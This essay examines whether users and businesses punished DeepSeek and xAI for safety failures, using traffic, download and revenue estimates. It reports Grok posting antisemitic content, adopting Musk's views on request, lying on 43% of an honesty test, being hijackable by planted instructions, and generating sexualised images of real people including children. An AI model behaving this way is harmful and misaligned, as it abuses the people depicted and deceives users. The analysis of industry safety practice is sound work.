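DeepSeek's share could fall without it losing users because the whole market was growing. Similarweb estimated 328.9 million visits to DeepSeek in December 2025, 298.3 million in January 2026, and 246.4 million in February, which is a shorter month. By September, monthly visits had risen to 356 million, more than in any of those three months, but Gemini and Claude grew faster.

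The bans probably didn't cause the decline in share. According to KrASIA, only 4.3% of the app's early users were American, so the worldwide total would have fallen only slightly even if all of them had stopped using it. Most of the bans also covered only public employees. A global figure can't show how many people stopped using DeepSeek in Italy, where the block went further, because gains in one country could offset large losses in another.

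A comparison with Perplexity, a small American rival in AI search that faced neither, gives limited evidence of whether the bans and bad test results were driving people away from DeepSeek. If they were, DeepSeek should have done worse than Perplexity.

| Similarweb estimate | DeepSeek | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits, January 2026 | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Visits, February 2026 | 246.4 million | 153.8 million |
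| Share of visits, September 2026 | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Visits, September 2026 | 356 million | About 94 million, calculated from its share |

Perplexity lost more than half its share in eight months, while DeepSeek lost less than a tenth. The two products do different things, and Perplexity had its own trouble as larger companies added search to their chatbots. But the comparison suggests that small chatbots were losing share to Google and Anthropic whether or not they were banned. It covers only 2026, so the early bans and Cisco's results may still have hurt DeepSeek somewhat in 2025.

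DeepSeek had also lost much of its original appeal. When R1 came out, it matched the best American reasoning model in mathematics and cost far less. By September 2025, CAISI had found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that one American model delivered similar performance for 35% less. V4 Pro regained the price advantage on most of CAISI's tests the following spring, but CAISI estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind those of the leading American models. Users who wanted the best free or cheap chatbot had reasons unrelated to safeguards to choose a competitor.

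Claude's rise over the same months is the evidence that best fits the race to the top. Its share of web visits went from 2.0% in January 2026 to 9.6% in September, nearly three times DeepSeek's. These totals do not show whether any of the new visitors came from DeepSeek or whether safety influenced their choice.

### Use that DeepSeek's own traffic misses

Website figures leave out much of DeepSeek's use, including its app. iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite, based on Similarweb data, that covers both mobile apps and websites. DeepSeek had 4% of visits from July to September 2026, in a market of more than 76 billion visits a month. That is roughly 3 billion visits a month, more than eight times its web traffic. The number of people is much smaller, since a visit to an app may be only a quick glance at a phone. Still,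 DeepSeek's share is about the same with apps included, so a collapse in app use that the web figures would miss is less likely.

Use of the open weights is much harder to count, because it appears in neither DeepSeek's traffic nor its revenue. Businesses that don't want to run the model themselves can rent access to a copy that another company hosts, and they may not tell their users which model the product uses.

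Downloads and API traffic give a partial view of this use. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's share of web visits was falling during the same months. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies.

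Neither figure measures customers directly. One download may serve a million people or go unused, and one company's software can send thousands of queries an hour. Percentage growth also looks large when the starting point is low. CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, provides a better comparison. NIST reports that Kimi's downloads in its first month were about 10% of R1's and less than 5% of those for OpenAI's gpt-oss. By this measure, gpt-oss had at least roughly twice as many early downloads as R1. DeepSeek was popular among people who wanted open weights, but they were willing to choose an American model when OpenAI offered one.

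Large American companies were among those distributing R1. A reader commenting on Cisco's post noted that Nvidia had packaged the model for its customers and Amazon had added it to two cloud services, Bedrock and SageMaker. The reader wondered why they would do this without mentioning risks on the scale Cisco described. One possible reason is that a company hosting the model can add its own filters. Another is that their customers wanted R1.

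A business therefore cannot tell from Cisco's results how safe a particular product built on R1 will be. CAISI similarly warns that the Chinese models it tested in 2026, which it ran on its own servers without extra filters, might behave differently through their developers' APIs or other hosts, especially in tests of safeguards. The models can be safer or less safe than in the tests, because some hosts add protections and some private users remove them.

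Third-party hosting seriously complicates the race to the top. Instead of switching to Claude, a bank that dislikes R1's weak safeguards can rent R1 from an American cloud provider, keep its data out of China, and buy filters from a company like Cisco. The bank cares enough about safety to pay for it, but its money goes to the host and the filter company. DeepSeek loses a possible API customer, though it might have lost that customer anyway over where its servers are. It has no reason to conclude that better refusal training would have won the bank back.

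This arrangement also doesn't prevent misuse by criminals, because the bank's filters make only the bank's chatbot safer and don't apply when someone downloads the same weights at home.

### What DeepSeek disclosed later

DeepSeek later published more about safety, most importantly in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Guo and colleagues added a safety report to its supplement, with results from public and in-house tests, multilingual tests and jailbreak tests. They acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content, and that people could weaken its protections by training the public weights further.

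Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated R1 much safer when DeepSeek's separate system for screening conversations was running. CAISI's assessment from the same month was less favourable, but the two are compatible because CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with newer ones such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, while GPT-4o was by then more than a year old. The screening system also covers only DeepSeek's own service.

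DeepSeek also disclosed more about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it makes public, quotes a DeepSeek document describing automatic filters that remove hate speech, pornography and violence from the data. The report gives DeepSeek credit for naming these methods and their purpose, but none for explaining how they work. The report's first 15 items are all about data, and DeepSeek earned a point on four of them.

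Peer review is the most likely reason for the new safety report. Referees can ask for missing evidence before a journal accepts a paper, and DeepSeek had a clear scientific motive to satisfy them. Some other additions addressed accusations that it had copied its rivals. In the supplement, DeepSeek said it had not intentionally trained its base model on synthetic data from OpenAI, although web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies still named DeepSeek among six Chinese companies linked to large-scale copying of American models through distillation.

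Lost customers are a less convincing explanation for the disclosures. DeepSeek published the safety report eight months after R1's launch, while downloads of its models were rising steeply, and the report described a model the company had already updated. Publishing it did not require DeepSeek to delay a release or withhold weights. V4 Pro's results under attack the following May suggest the added documentation had not led to much stronger safeguards.

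## Grok 4's release without a safety report in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X. The next day, xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without a system card. The company had also failed to deliver the finished safety framework it had promised by May. xAI's customers therefore had a much clearer warning than DeepSeek's users, who had little way of knowing how weak R1's safeguards were when the app took off. If customers leave AI companies over failures they can see, xAI should have lost some that month.

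### The draft framework and its missed deadline

xAI first put a safety policy in writing in February 2025, the month in which it released Grok 3. It had already promised something of the kind. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that xAI joined other AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in committing to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks.

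In its draft framework, xAI (2025) listed tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking and troubleshooting virology experiments. It would consider Grok's safeguards adequate only if the model's scores stayed within certain thresholds, but it had not set them. The draft gives each threshold as "X%", followed by an example figure. It also covers only "future models not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3 and may have excluded Grok 4, if xAI had started work on it by February.

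xAI promised an updated version within three months. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reports that the deadline of 10 May passed without one, as a watchdog group called The Midas Project had pointed out. The final version is dated 20 August, so xAI launched Grok 4 in July with no finished safety framework.

### The antisemitic posts

The trouble began when xAI updated Grok to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias", according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a line from Grok's system prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

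On Tuesday 8 July, a version of Grok earlier than Grok 4 began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that xAI took the chatbot offline, and that Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in conversations with users a few weeks before.

Musk and xAI gave different explanations. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the company would fix it. In a post-mortem on 12 July, xAI blamed different prompts from the one Willison had quoted, including a line describing Grok as unafraid to offend people. The company also apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced".

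Both explanations attribute the fault to how Grok responded to instructions, and xAI could rewrite its own instructions in minutes. Willison relays Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the system prompt would not push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking argued that if one could do that to Grok, xAI must have been much less careful in building the model.

xAI later admitted to weaknesses of a similar kind. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which came out that August, the company wrote that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes, and that outsiders could hijack them with planted instructions. This does not explain the antisemitism, but it supports Bicking's view that the problem went beyond one badly worded prompt.

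Grok 4 soon had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the earlier posts and called itself "MechaHitler" again. When they asked its opinion on a subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said and adopted that view. xAI changed the prompts again and published the changes.

### The launch and its critics

Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July in an hour-long demonstration. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that he called the model "Ph.D. level in everything" and that nobody on stage mentioned the previous day's posts. xAI published no system card with Grok 4, and Nolan reports that it hadn't published one for any earlier Grok model.

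Researchers at rival companies objected publicly the following week. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, wrote that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible", and that without a system card nobody could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested for safety before launch and documented their findings, while xAI did neither.

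Marks seems to have overstated the lack of testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4. He called the claim that it had run none "false" in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. But he gave no results, and xAI did not answer questions from Fortune or TechCrunch. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong claimed to have found no meaningful safeguards in the model.

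Two of the critics' employers competed with xAI, and one of them, OpenAI, had a poor record on safety reports. It had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had also taken months to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Still, it was easy to verify that xAI's report was missing, and nobody at the company claimed that one existed.

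### Downloads and revenue in the same weeks

The figures below are Appfigures' estimates of Grok's sales on iPhones and iPads in the days around the launch, as reported in ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with “Waifu” Companion* (2025).

| Date in July 2025 | What happened | Daily downloads | Daily gross revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Antisemitic posts on X; last day before the launch | 52,000 | $99,000 |
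| 11 July | Two days after the launch of Grok 4 | 197,000 | $419,000 |
| 14 July | xAI introduced its AI companions | About 122,000, calculated from the next day's rise | $310,000 |
| 15 July | First full day of the companions | 171,000 | $337,000 |

Daily revenue more than quadrupled within three days of the antisemitic posts and was still more than triple its earlier level a week after them.

The companions were animated characters available in the app to subscribers paying $30 a month. TechCrunch describes one as a "hyper-sexualized anime girl" and another as an aggressive panda. Barak complained that they amplified the emotional dependence some people already develop on chatbots. Most of the jump in revenue came before the companions were released, although ProPakistani credits one of them with it in a headline. Revenue rose only 9% the day after their release, although downloads rose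 40%.

The growth lasted through the summer. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) estimates that the app's monthly revenue, after app store fees, rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. No competitor grew as fast over those months. The venture capital firm a16z reported that mobile use rose by nearly 40% in July and that the app had more than 20 million monthly users.

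The posts were a highly visible AI safety failure. People who paid for Grok that week could hardly have missed the news, and many of them used the social network where it happened. If they cared about the failure, they cared more about getting a stronger model.

However, the estimates can't show how many customers xAI lost because of the posts, since Grok 4 came out the next day. Without the posts, revenue might have risen fivefold. People who found the posts intolerable may also have avoided Musk's products already, and so had no subscription to cancel. The app figures also exclude businesses, which use the API and have more to lose if a chatbot insults their customers. Willison thought developers would be harder to win back, and wrote that "absurd self-inflicted mistakes like this do not build developer trust".

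Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, but gives business buyers an unusually direct warning about it. In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, Microsoft says it found the model "less aligned" in its own tests than others it sells in the same way, with a higher risk of producing harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Buyers need this sort of information to choose a safer product. Microsoft still sold the model, so it evidently expected some customers to read the warning and buy anyway.

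### The Defense Department contract

On 14 July, six days after the antisemitic posts, the US Defense Department's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department can spend under each contract, so xAI had not made $200 million in sales from the deal. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI also announced that day that its products were available to purchase.

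Officials had probably chosen the four companies before 8 July, because large contracts take time to arrange. They could have postponed xAI's award after the posts but did not. As a result, xAI received the same contract ceiling as Anthropic, the safety leader, despite having no system card. The department could still have attached different safety conditions to each contract.

Senator Richard Blumenthal had been pressing xAI since February about conflicts of interest between Musk's company and Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency. *Letter from Blumenthal to xAI* (Blumenthal, 2025) asks about these conflicts and calls xAI's previous answer "blatantly, brazenly unresponsive". The dispute began months before Grok 4 and concerned favouritism, not what the chatbot might say or help people do.

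The contract did not lead to wide use of Grok in government. Gizmodo cites a Reuters review of federal records for 2025, which list over 400 uses of AI with a named supplier.

| Supplier | Uses in the federal records for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 234 |
| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

The other rows don't fit the explanation that xAI had only three uses because its safeguards were weak. OpenAI had nine times as many uses as Anthropic, whose safeguards were at least as strict. xAI also didn't announce its availability until July, so it had less than half the year to win federal work. By the spring of 2026, the military had cleared Grok for use in classified systems, along with models from several other companies.

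### What xAI published afterwards

xAI published its final framework and the Grok 4 model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The card has real content. It reports tests of Grok's willingness to help with crimes, its resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, its honesty, and its knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

The biology results are the most striking, especially beside the example thresholds in the February draft.

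| Test | Example threshold in the draft | Average human expert | Grok 4 through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting virology experiments) | 15% | 22.1% | 60% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 38.4% | 47% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous knowledge of biology) | 65% | – | 87% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous knowledge of hacking) | 50% | – | 79% |
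| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | – | 43% |

Grok 4 far exceeded every example threshold, but it would not necessarily have failed the draft's test. xAI switched off the safeguards to measure what the model knew, whereas the draft used the thresholds to judge whether safeguards were adequate. The scores do show that for six weeks the public had a model that far outscored expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory skill, with no published information about its risks. xAI wrote in the card that it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, but did not say when it had switched them on.

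The final framework (xAI, 2025) has none of those five thresholds but sets two others. Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 passed the second by lying on 43% of the MASK questions, and a limit that high would rarely delay a launch.

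xAI also weakened several promises between the draft and the final version. In the draft, it "would immediately notify" the police if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, and would shut down a system that made one materially more likely. In the final version it "may" do each of these things. The draft had allowed some vetted users, such as safety auditors, to get answers that Grok would refuse to give other people. The final version adds "large enterprise customers under contract" to the examples. On the other hand, it is much more specific about biological weapons, listing the steps in making one for which Grok must not give substantial help.

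According to the card, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even under jailbreak attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that it did worse on jailbreak tests than comparable models. The two companies may have used different attacks, or Microsoft may have tested the model without xAI's system prompt. The second possibility matters because xAI credits the prompt with much of the improvement in refusals and calls it the main safeguard against lying and political bias. In July, changing a few lines of a prompt had quickly altered Grok's behaviour.

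xAI went on publishing model cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a fixed set of instructions that reminds the model of the safety policy whenever a business uses it through the API. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, both reuse the refusal test that xAI wrote for Grok 4. Reusing it makes the models easier to compare, but a company that trains its models against a familiar test may eventually learn little from it. The April card also describes training Grok to reason about the refusal policy itself, which could make it less dependent on the prompt.

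The cards became longer in the summer of 2026, mostly because xAI added material that wasn't about safety. xAI writes in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, that the card's "primary purpose" is to describe the model's capabilities, and the first dozen or so pages cover coding, office work, research and search. According to later sections, Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak attacks and was dishonest in 0.67% of cases on a version of MASK. The dishonesty rate isn't comparable with Grok 4's 43%, because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying.

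Grok 4.5 may also have come out before its model card. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, gives a public launch date of 9 July and complains that there was no safety documentation. The article is a weak source and appears to be machine-written, but the card's date is consistent with it. If the article is right, the delay between release and card had shrunk from six weeks to five days. In August, xAI had to correct its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the card's date, including results on hacking, self-harm and honesty. The public correction suggests that xAI at least treats its results as claims that someone might check.

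Few people at xAI seem to have been available to do this work. The safety team had about six people at the end of 2025 and had reportedly shrunk since, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, which relayed a June 2026 report by The Information. Some engineers had left after being assigned to Ani, the sexualised anime companion, and others were shocked by users' fake sexual images of real people. When employees who object resign, the company loses people who might have argued for stricter practice, whereas Amodei expected people's choice of employer to push companies towards safety.

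### Whether customers, critics or law prompted the change

California law had the clearest effect on xAI's documents. The state's requirement that leading AI companies publish safety reports was still a bill when TechCrunch covered the criticism in July 2025. By 30 December, xAI (2025) had revised its framework and declared that it complied with the resulting act. The August framework had focused on events that might kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but the December version uses the act's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured.

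In the next revision of its framework, in June 2026, xAI took its main categories of risk from a code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, and added large-scale manipulation to the dangers it assesses (xAI, 2026). It also made a firmer commitment, to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But this version contains no numerical thresholds, not even the lenient one for lying, so outsiders have less to hold the company to.

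xAI's reasons for publishing the August 2025 documents are less clear. They came five weeks after Barak and Marks complained, which suggests that criticism had some effect. But xAI had been promising a framework since February, and its model card mentions customers in the EU, so European law may already have been a reason too. I think the critics deserve some credit for the timing but less for the content, because a model card requires test results and Hendrycks had said in July that xAI had some.

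Rivals influenced the content more directly. xAI measured flattery with a test from Anthropic and persuasiveness with one from OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts xAI's framework among twelve that AI companies have published since Anthropic's in 2023. This resembles the copying of good practice that Amodei hoped for, but a company can adopt a rival's format and tests while setting itself much easier thresholds.

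There is little sign that xAI published the August documents because it had lost customers, since consumer revenue was at a record high at the time. Businesses may have asked for documentation to show their purchasing departments, and Microsoft does direct Azure customers to xAI's model card. But a model card was enough to meet that demand, whatever its results, and Microsoft sold the model with its own unflattering assessment attached.

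## Grok's sexualised image scandal and its users in 2026

People who kept paying for Grok after its antisemitic posts of July 2025 probably did so despite the posts. That explanation fits less well for the scandal that began in late December, when users asked Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs, and it complied. Some of those who installed the app over the next few weeks may have come because it lacked a safeguard against this. The premise that buyers prefer the safer product is wrong for customers like these, and a company that adds the safeguard loses their business.

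### What Grok produced and what xAI restricted

Users could publicly ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture that someone had posted of themselves, and the account would publish the result. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that users had been making such requests increasingly often since late December. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

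Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Oh's rate would give about 1.4 million over the same period, which is reasonably close. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, which doesn't directly contradict that estimate, since a picture can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

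The users who ordered the pictures got what they wanted, so most of the harm was an externality.

xAI and X, which belonged to the same company, restricted the feature in stages. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, was already involved by then. Its early steps appear in Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, and X's second announcement in Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*.

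| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users |
| 8 January | X restricted the feature for the first time |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X said it would stop users depicting people in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothing, but only where such images are illegal |
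| 26 January | The European Commission opened its own investigation |

X first acted one day before Ofcom's deadline, and again two days after the formal investigation began. These dates fit a report by The Information, relayed in The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*, that xAI knew about the images and did nothing until regulators pressured it. None of these accounts mentions pressure from paying customers.

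Reuters found in early February that Grok's account on X had stopped producing sexualised images but that the separate Grok chatbot still made them (CNA, 2026). The chatbot did so even when Reuters' testers told it that the subjects had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026). Ofcom, however, says that in January xAI had also blocked the separate service from generating or showing real people in revealing clothes. The block may have applied only in some countries or worked badly.

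xAI never tried to remove sexual content in general. Grok kept its "Spicy" mode for explicit images, and PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes Musk's rule from March: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." Grok Imagine is xAI's image and video generator.

### Downloads and daily users

Grok's use rose sharply in January and fell from the spring onwards. Most of the estimates come from Apptopia, a firm that tracks mobile apps. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) covers Grok's share of daily users in the United States, and Kantrowitz's *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) reports Apptopia's daily download figures. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* gives monthly download totals for January and April from another firm, AppMagic.

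| Period | US daily-user share | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.6% | – |
| August 2025 | 12% | – |
| December 2025 | 12.0% | About 500,000 a day late in the month |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | Close to 1 million a day early in the month; over 20 million in total |
| February 2026 | Over 15% | – |
| April 2026 | – | 8.3 million in total |
| May 2026, with Meta AI added to the group | 10.6% | – |
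| June 2026, with Meta AI added to the group | 8.7% | – |
| August 2026 | – | 1.9 million, in the US only |

Grok's growth in 2025 came early in the year, and its share was about 12% in both August and December. Apptopia's March brief describes Grok as having gained share "steadily" between August 2025 and February 2026, but nearly all of that gain came in January, when the images were in the news. ChatGPT was losing daily users in the United States at the time, which would have raised Grok's share a little even if Grok had gained no users.

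The burst of downloads seems to have been short, with the rate back to normal well before the end of January. If Grok had about a million downloads a day for the first eight days of the month, until X restricted the feature, that leaves roughly 12 million for the other 23 days, or about 520,000 a day. This is almost exactly the rate in late December. The calculation is only a rough check because it combines two firms' estimates and assumes how long the peak lasted.

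Some of the new users stayed after downloads slowed. Apptopia estimates that Grok's daily users in the United States were still increasing in February. By then, users were spending nearly 22 minutes a day in the app, up from under 14 in August, and the share of users it lost each month had fallen by seven percentage points to about 36%.

Reuters reported a higher January figure on 13 February, putting Grok's US market share at 17.8%, ChatGPT's at 52.9% and Gemini's at 29.4%. These add up to about 100%, which leaves no share for any other chatbot. Reuters appears to have taken the Apptopia data from *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) and recalculated the shares as if the three largest apps were the whole market. The original shares were 45.3% for ChatGPT, 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok, which total 85.7%, and dividing each by that total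 gives Reuters' figures.

| App, January 2026 | Share of Apptopia's full group | Share of the three apps alone | Reuters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% |

The tenth-of-a-point difference for Grok is probably due to rounding. The same division also reproduces Reuters' January 2025 figures to within a tenth of a point. The 17.8% is therefore the same estimate as the 15.2% and does not independently confirm it.

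Changes to the group of apps also exaggerate the later fall. Apptopia's July brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), added Meta AI, which lowered every other app's share. The August edition (Blacker, 2026) puts Meta AI at 15% of the group in June. Without it, Grok's 8.7% would have been about 10.2%. On a like-for-like basis, Grok therefore lost about a third of its share between January and June, whereas the published figures suggest a loss of more than 40%.

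Grok's daily users in the United States also fell, by 28.2% between April and June, according to the July brief. In August, the most recent month in Apptopia's September brief, xAI released Grok 4.6, US downloads rose 16.6%, and daily users rose 1.9%, their first increase since February. The group as a whole lost 3.9% of its daily users that month, so Grok's share must have gone up a little. But the average time people spent in Grok fell 13.5%, while it rose 6.8% across the other apps.

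xAI also found new users that autumn with Grok Bot, an AI agent that handles email and other office tasks. Similarweb estimated that its daily users worldwide went from about 155,000 on 20 September to about 600,000 on 26 October, according to TelecomTalk's *Grok Bots Paid-Only Model Attracts Users*. Grok Bot has no free version, and its growth suggests that xAI could attract paying customers with a product that had nothing to do with sexual images. Some of those customers may have moved over from the main app.

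### Why people came in January

Kantrowitz notes that downloads jumped just as news broke that Grok would undress people in images on request. The timing suggests that the scandal helped to bring people in, but their reasons could have varied. Some presumably wanted to make such images. Others may have learned from the coverage that Grok would produce legal pornography and wanted that, or just been curious about an app that was being widely reported on.

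The best evidence of demand for sexual content is an estimate by two former xAI employees, which The Information published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's account of that report, they thought well over half of Grok's traffic went to pornographic images and videos, sexual role-play and other adult material. Even Grok's coding model often received requests for pornography. Bell (2026) covers the same report in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*. The former employees had inside knowledge of the product, but there were only two of them, and "traffic" could mean requests, users or computing time. A few heavy users making thousands of videos could account for most of the traffic even if most customers used Grok for other things.

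xAI's output of images is consistent with the estimate. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and reported before listing its shares that Grok had generated 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter. An xAI executive boasted in February that Grok was making six times as many images as Google's popular generator, Nano Banana. Neither company said what the images showed.

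Apptopia estimated that 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, compared with 49.9% of ChatGPT's. Kantrowitz connects this with features such as Grok's flirtatious anime companion. But 77.8% of Claude's users were also men, even though Claude has no such companion, which weakens the case for that connection.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, gave Reuters a different explanation for Grok's growth: "I suspect that cross-promotion with X is the biggest reason". X puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes premium access to it in some subscriptions. This promotion probably explains much of Grok's rise from 1.6% to 12% of US daily users during 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for the growth in January 2026, because Grok had long been part of X and X's web traffic rose only 2.7% that month.

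The two explanations, promotion on X and the missing safeguard, also overlap. Grok posted the undressed images publicly on X, so each one advertised to X's users what the chatbot could do. The two factors may have made each other more effective, and no published estimate separates their effects.

Grok grew more slowly on the web than in its app. Similarweb estimated that visits to Grok's site rose 16%, from 271.2 million in December to 314 million in January, according to Philenews' *Το Grok του Μασκ*. It was the fourth monthly rise in a row. Gemini's visits rose by more than 19% in the same month without a comparable scandal. However, 53.8% of Grok's visitors in January were new, the highest proportion for any major chatbot, which is consistent with publicity bringing people in.

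### Whether the missing safeguards were the product

Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". If she is right, their absence was a selling point for xAI. Musk has often presented Grok's lack of restraint as an advantage, and SpaceX told investors that it had "designed" some modes to be "less reserved". The Decoder describes xAI as serving a market that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google won't, although OpenAI was by then planning an adult mode for ChatGPT.

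The argument is strong for adult content and much weaker for images of people who had not consented. The two need different safeguards. A company can let adults make pornography about imaginary characters and still refuse to make a classmate look naked in a photograph. Most of what the two former employees described could have continued under that rule. Their estimate is therefore evidence that many customers like permissive products, but it doesn't show how many wanted to be able to abuse real people.

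The public sexualised images of real people were also a tiny part of what Grok made. It produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The xAI executive's figure of 6 billion images in 30 days works out at 200 million a day, a thousand times as many. The periods don't match exactly, and nobody outside xAI could count the images people made privately in the app, so the true proportion of sexualised images may have been far higher. Still, xAI could probably have blocked the abusive requests at the start and kept most of its image business.

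If so, xAI may have gained little commercially, apart from attention, by lacking a safeguard against undressing real people. Understaffing may also explain why the safeguard was missing. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users. A team that small could easily fail to build a filter that the company would have wanted. Understaffing does not excuse the eight days between Musk's bikini picture and the first restriction, by which time xAI knew what was happening.

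### Why people left in the spring

Republic World attributes the fall in downloads to the restrictions on Grok's image features and a wave of international bans. The restrictions probably ended the January rush, since downloads seem to have returned to normal around when X introduced them. They do not explain the loss of daily users well, because that began at least a month and a half later. Daily users in the United States were still increasing in February, after both of X's announcements.

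Bans can't explain the American figures either, because the US government did not ban Grok, but they may have reduced downloads elsewhere. The Associated Press reported that several governments had banned the service or issued warnings, and Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) mentions action in Malaysia and Indonesia. Without download figures by country, it's impossible to say how much of the drop from 20 million to 8.3 million came from places where Grok was unavailable.

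Fading novelty fits the evidence better. Apptopia classed 57% of Grok's remaining users in the summer as high-frequency, the second-highest share among the major chatbots. That share had grown as the total number of users fell, so the people leaving were casual users. People who install an app because it is in the news often stop opening it within a few months. But novelty isn't the whole explanation, because the most committed users were losing interest too. By August, the time the top 10% of users spent in the app had fallen for three months in a row.

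Competition probably did Grok more lasting damage than the scandal. Chatbot use in the United States kept growing until May, so for about three months Grok was shrinking in an expanding market. Claude's share of daily users rose from 1.3% in December to 16.6% in July, and Meta AI became the second-largest app. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app, which had no part in the scandal, did much worse than Grok, losing 84% of its daily users between March and July.

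Apptopia also found that a growing proportion of Grok's users were opening Claude and ChatGPT as well. On average, Grok users spent more time in Grok after downloading either rival than before. However, the average included only people who opened Grok on a given day. It left out anyone who had switched to Claude completely, so the increase doesn't rule out that Grok lost users to its rivals.

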